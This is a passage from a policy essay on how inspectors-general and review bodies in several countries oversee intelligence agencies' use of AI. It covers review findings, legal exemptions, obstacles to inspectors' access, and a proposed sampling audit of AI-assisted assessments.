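*NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026) summarises one of the most recent completed reviews, a classified study of New Zealand's security service and its signals intelligence agency. Horsley, as inspector-general, examined how the two agencies assess, approve and deploy AI, and found them cautious. But their guidance was scattered across several document systems, and some of their paperwork described risks poorly. The agencies told him they were fixing some of the gaps, and they have set up an expert group to keep a central list of AI systems and develop a risk framework.

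Horsley was reassured that neither agency let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs for decisions. He also reported that they used it to sort large amounts of data for people to analyse, which can still influence those people's judgements. His "impression" was that both agencies understood that a person needs to verify the machine's output, but the summary gives no figures for how often staff do so or how many errors they catch.

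Australia's inspector-general looked at six agencies in early 2024, mainly by sending them written questions. In *Preliminary Inquiry*, Jessup (2024) found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights and decided against a full inquiry. He warned that AI can be opaque and that staff may rely on it too much. He recommended that agencies keep improving their governance and make their systems easier to audit. He also advised them to work with policymakers so that new AI laws would not prevent their activities, which is an unusual recommendation from a watchdog. The inquiry is now more than two years old and relied heavily on the agencies' own accounts.

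Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has the strongest stated access of these bodies, and it is using that access to review AI. In a letter dated 27 October 2025, it notified ministers that its *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) would examine how departments define, use and govern AI. NSIRA's chair, Marie Deschamps, expected the study to reveal "potential gaps or risks", according to CJME. In January 2026, CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reported that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service was about to start a pilot of AI for transcription and translation. NSIRA does not appear to have published any findings from the review as of early October 2026.

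In its latest relevant review, the Dutch committee reported in July 2026 on how the civilian and military services handle bulk datasets, large collections that mostly concern people who are not under investigation. According to *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the committee found that too many staff had access, and that the services kept data too long and used it for purposes the rules did not allow. In a letter to the Senate, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), Dutch ministers accepted most of the 13 recommendations in whole or in part.

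*Dutch Intelligence Got Caught Feeding Citizen Data Into Its Own AI*, a blog post by The CyberSec Guru, claims in its headline that the misuse involved AI, but a blog headline is weak evidence. Even if the claim is right, the breach concerns which data the services were allowed to use, and a model built on unlawfully used data could still give accurate answers.

Neither of the British bodies appears to have published a review of the quality of AI-assisted assessments. Computer Weekly reported that Brian Leveson, speaking as commissioner at a 2025 event, said AI was transforming public authorities. The parliamentary committee is better placed than the commissioner to examine analysis, because its remit includes the assessment work of the Joint Intelligence Organisation.

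### What a review of accuracy would take

Cooke's inspection of West Midlands Police, which compared a risk report with the evidence, comes closest to the missing kind of review. But it examined a police document and followed a public scandal. To learn how often AI-assisted products go wrong, an inspector needs a random sample, including products nobody has complained about.

Suppose an inspector picks 200 AI-assisted assessments and gives a cleared specialist three hours to trace the main judgements in each one back to the reports. That takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. If ten of the assessments contain a main judgement that the reports do not support, the estimated rate is 5 per cent, and the true rate is probably between about 3 and 9 per cent. Checking another 200 written without AI would double the work but show whether AI had raised or lowered the rate. Without that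 comparison, critics could blame AI for mistakes that analysts also make without it.

The specialists should also search the collection for important reports that an assessment left out, though this would take longer. They should not know which products used AI, since that might influence their verdicts. The project would be modest for a government audit. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board has already reviewed hundreds of CIA reports for bias, so reading products in bulk is possible.

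### Where AI law stops

Lawmakers have mostly left intelligence agencies out of general AI laws. The EU AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public agencies or private contractors. A company that sells the same chatbot to hospitals and an intelligence service must still follow the act for that product, but the service's own use of it for national security is exempt. A Dutch analyst's use of AI is therefore a matter for Dutch intelligence law and the CTIVD.

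The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not require countries to apply it to AI activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and be consistent with international law, including human rights obligations. A government could choose to apply the convention to its agencies anyway.

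*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a report by the campaign group Privacy International dated 3 November 2026, examines the British rules. It finds that intelligence agencies can obtain exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. It also concludes that the Investigatory Powers Act, the main law on surveillance, leaves serious gaps where AI is involved. The group wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses, especially in automated decision-making. No government reply appears to be public.

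Its legal criticism has some force. The Data Protection Act 2018 has a separate part for the intelligence services, and a minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that national security requires an exemption. A companion essay by Privacy International goes further and says British agencies are using AI "with few guardrails or consequences". That claim is harder to establish from outside, because the researchers had to rely on procurement notices, leaks, official statements and other countries' practices. They could describe what agencies are probably doing but not which internal rules they follow. The surveillance law also requires warrants and inspection for intrusive powers, even if it was not written with LLMs in mind.

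Closing these gaps would mainly protect people whose data the agencies process. That is important, but an assessment can wrongly predict an attack by Torvia without breaching anyone's privacy or equality rights. A legislature that wanted inspectors to check analysis would have to say so separately, as Congress did with its standards for finished intelligence.

### What gets in an inspector's way

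Inspectors cannot always get the information they have a right to see. The Intelligence Community Inspector General is entitled by law to "direct access" to everything relevant, but said in 2026 that the office had no technical means of opening most records held outside ODNI. Its staff often have to ask the agency concerned for help, sometimes from a unit led by the people under review. The office experienced substantial delays in the six months to March 2026. An inspector who wanted the prompts behind an assessment might therefore depend on the analyst's managers to find them.

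Agencies may not know enough about commercial AI to answer an inspector's questions. FBI staff told the Department of Justice OIG that suppliers may build AI into a product without disclosing it. The bureau can be certain whether a product contains AI only if it receives a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, and few suppliers provide one. Suppliers also do not have to have their products independently tested for accuracy. An inspector could learn from a full list of components that a search tool contains an LLM, but not how often the LLM leaves out a qualifier such as "unless".

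Inspectors could still test such a model on documents with known answers if the contract allows this and the right version still exists. A supplier may have withdrawn the version used for a 2026 assessment by the time someone questions that assessment. Agencies that run models on their own machines could avoid this by keeping a copy of each version that contributed to finished intelligence.

Poor records are a harder problem, because nobody can recreate them afterwards. AI can shape an assessment without leaving a trace in the text or endnotes, so an inspector might not be able to tell which products to sample. Horsley found that guidance and documentation were already scattered while New Zealand's agencies were using AI cautiously, and he wants an up-to-date source of information for each tool. A log of prompts and retrieved reports would be more helpful for reviewing an individual assessment,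 if the agency kept it long enough.

Inspectors also need staff who understand both AI and intelligence. FBI staff told auditors that private companies pay more and that many skilled applicants fail background checks. Inspectors general probably face the same difficulty, since they recruit from the same small group. In early 2025 the Intelligence Community Inspector General reported that the office had delayed or deferred all its discretionary work because of limited resources. A year later, the office said a reorganisation had created more room for such work, but reviews that Congress has not ordered are still the easiest to postpone.

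There is also no agreed way to measure the risks. The Justice Department's inspector general has warned of "a lack of robust and verifiable measurement methods" for the risk and trustworthiness of AI, according to MeriTalk. Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by grading finished assessments, as in the sample of 200, because experienced analysts can tell whether the reports support a judgement without knowing how the model works.

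### The case for secrecy and the reply to it

Agencies have good reasons for keeping error data secret, since an adversary could use it to avoid detection. Even a finding that seems harmless can reveal which languages an agency collects, or that it has access to a particular kind of source. Each additional person who sees the material increases the risk of a leak. Analysts may also be less frank in their notes and prompts if they expect an inspector to read them.

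Cleared inspectors can deal with most of this, because they can see the secret material and publish only what is safe. Horsley wrote a classified report with the technical details and a short public summary of his conclusions. An inspector who checked 200 assessments could similarly publish the share that contained unsupported judgements, the difference AI made, and whether the agency accepted the recommendations. Those findings would not help Torvia hide its brigades. The tools' names, the subjects of the assessments and the individual mistakes would stay in the classified version, which the legislature's intelligence committee could read.

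This does not remove the agencies' worry about frankness, so inspectors could reasonably agree not to use honest mistakes in a sample as grounds for discipline. The public also has to trust inspectors whose work it cannot check, which is harder when inspectors seem easy to replace. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen American inspectors general in January 2025, and acting inspectors general issued both the NSA and the intelligence community reports that spring.

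Inspectors can also do work that the public and parliament never hear about. The CTIVD updated its oversight procedures in May 2026 to describe ways of working other than the formal report. In parliamentary questions reproduced by 1848, a Dutch site, members asked how the government would ensure that parliament learned enough about completed inquiries. Informal oversight may fix a fault sooner, since a formal report takes months, but legislators who never hear of the fault cannot ask whether other agencies have it too.

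Horsley has started discussing with New Zealand's agencies how to build independent oversight into their AI systems while adoption is still early. Doing the same at the larger American agencies would mean that, before the next contracts are signed, inspectors get their own access to logs and a right to test commercial models. Adding these powers later would cost more, and the records of the first AI-assisted assessments might be gone by then.
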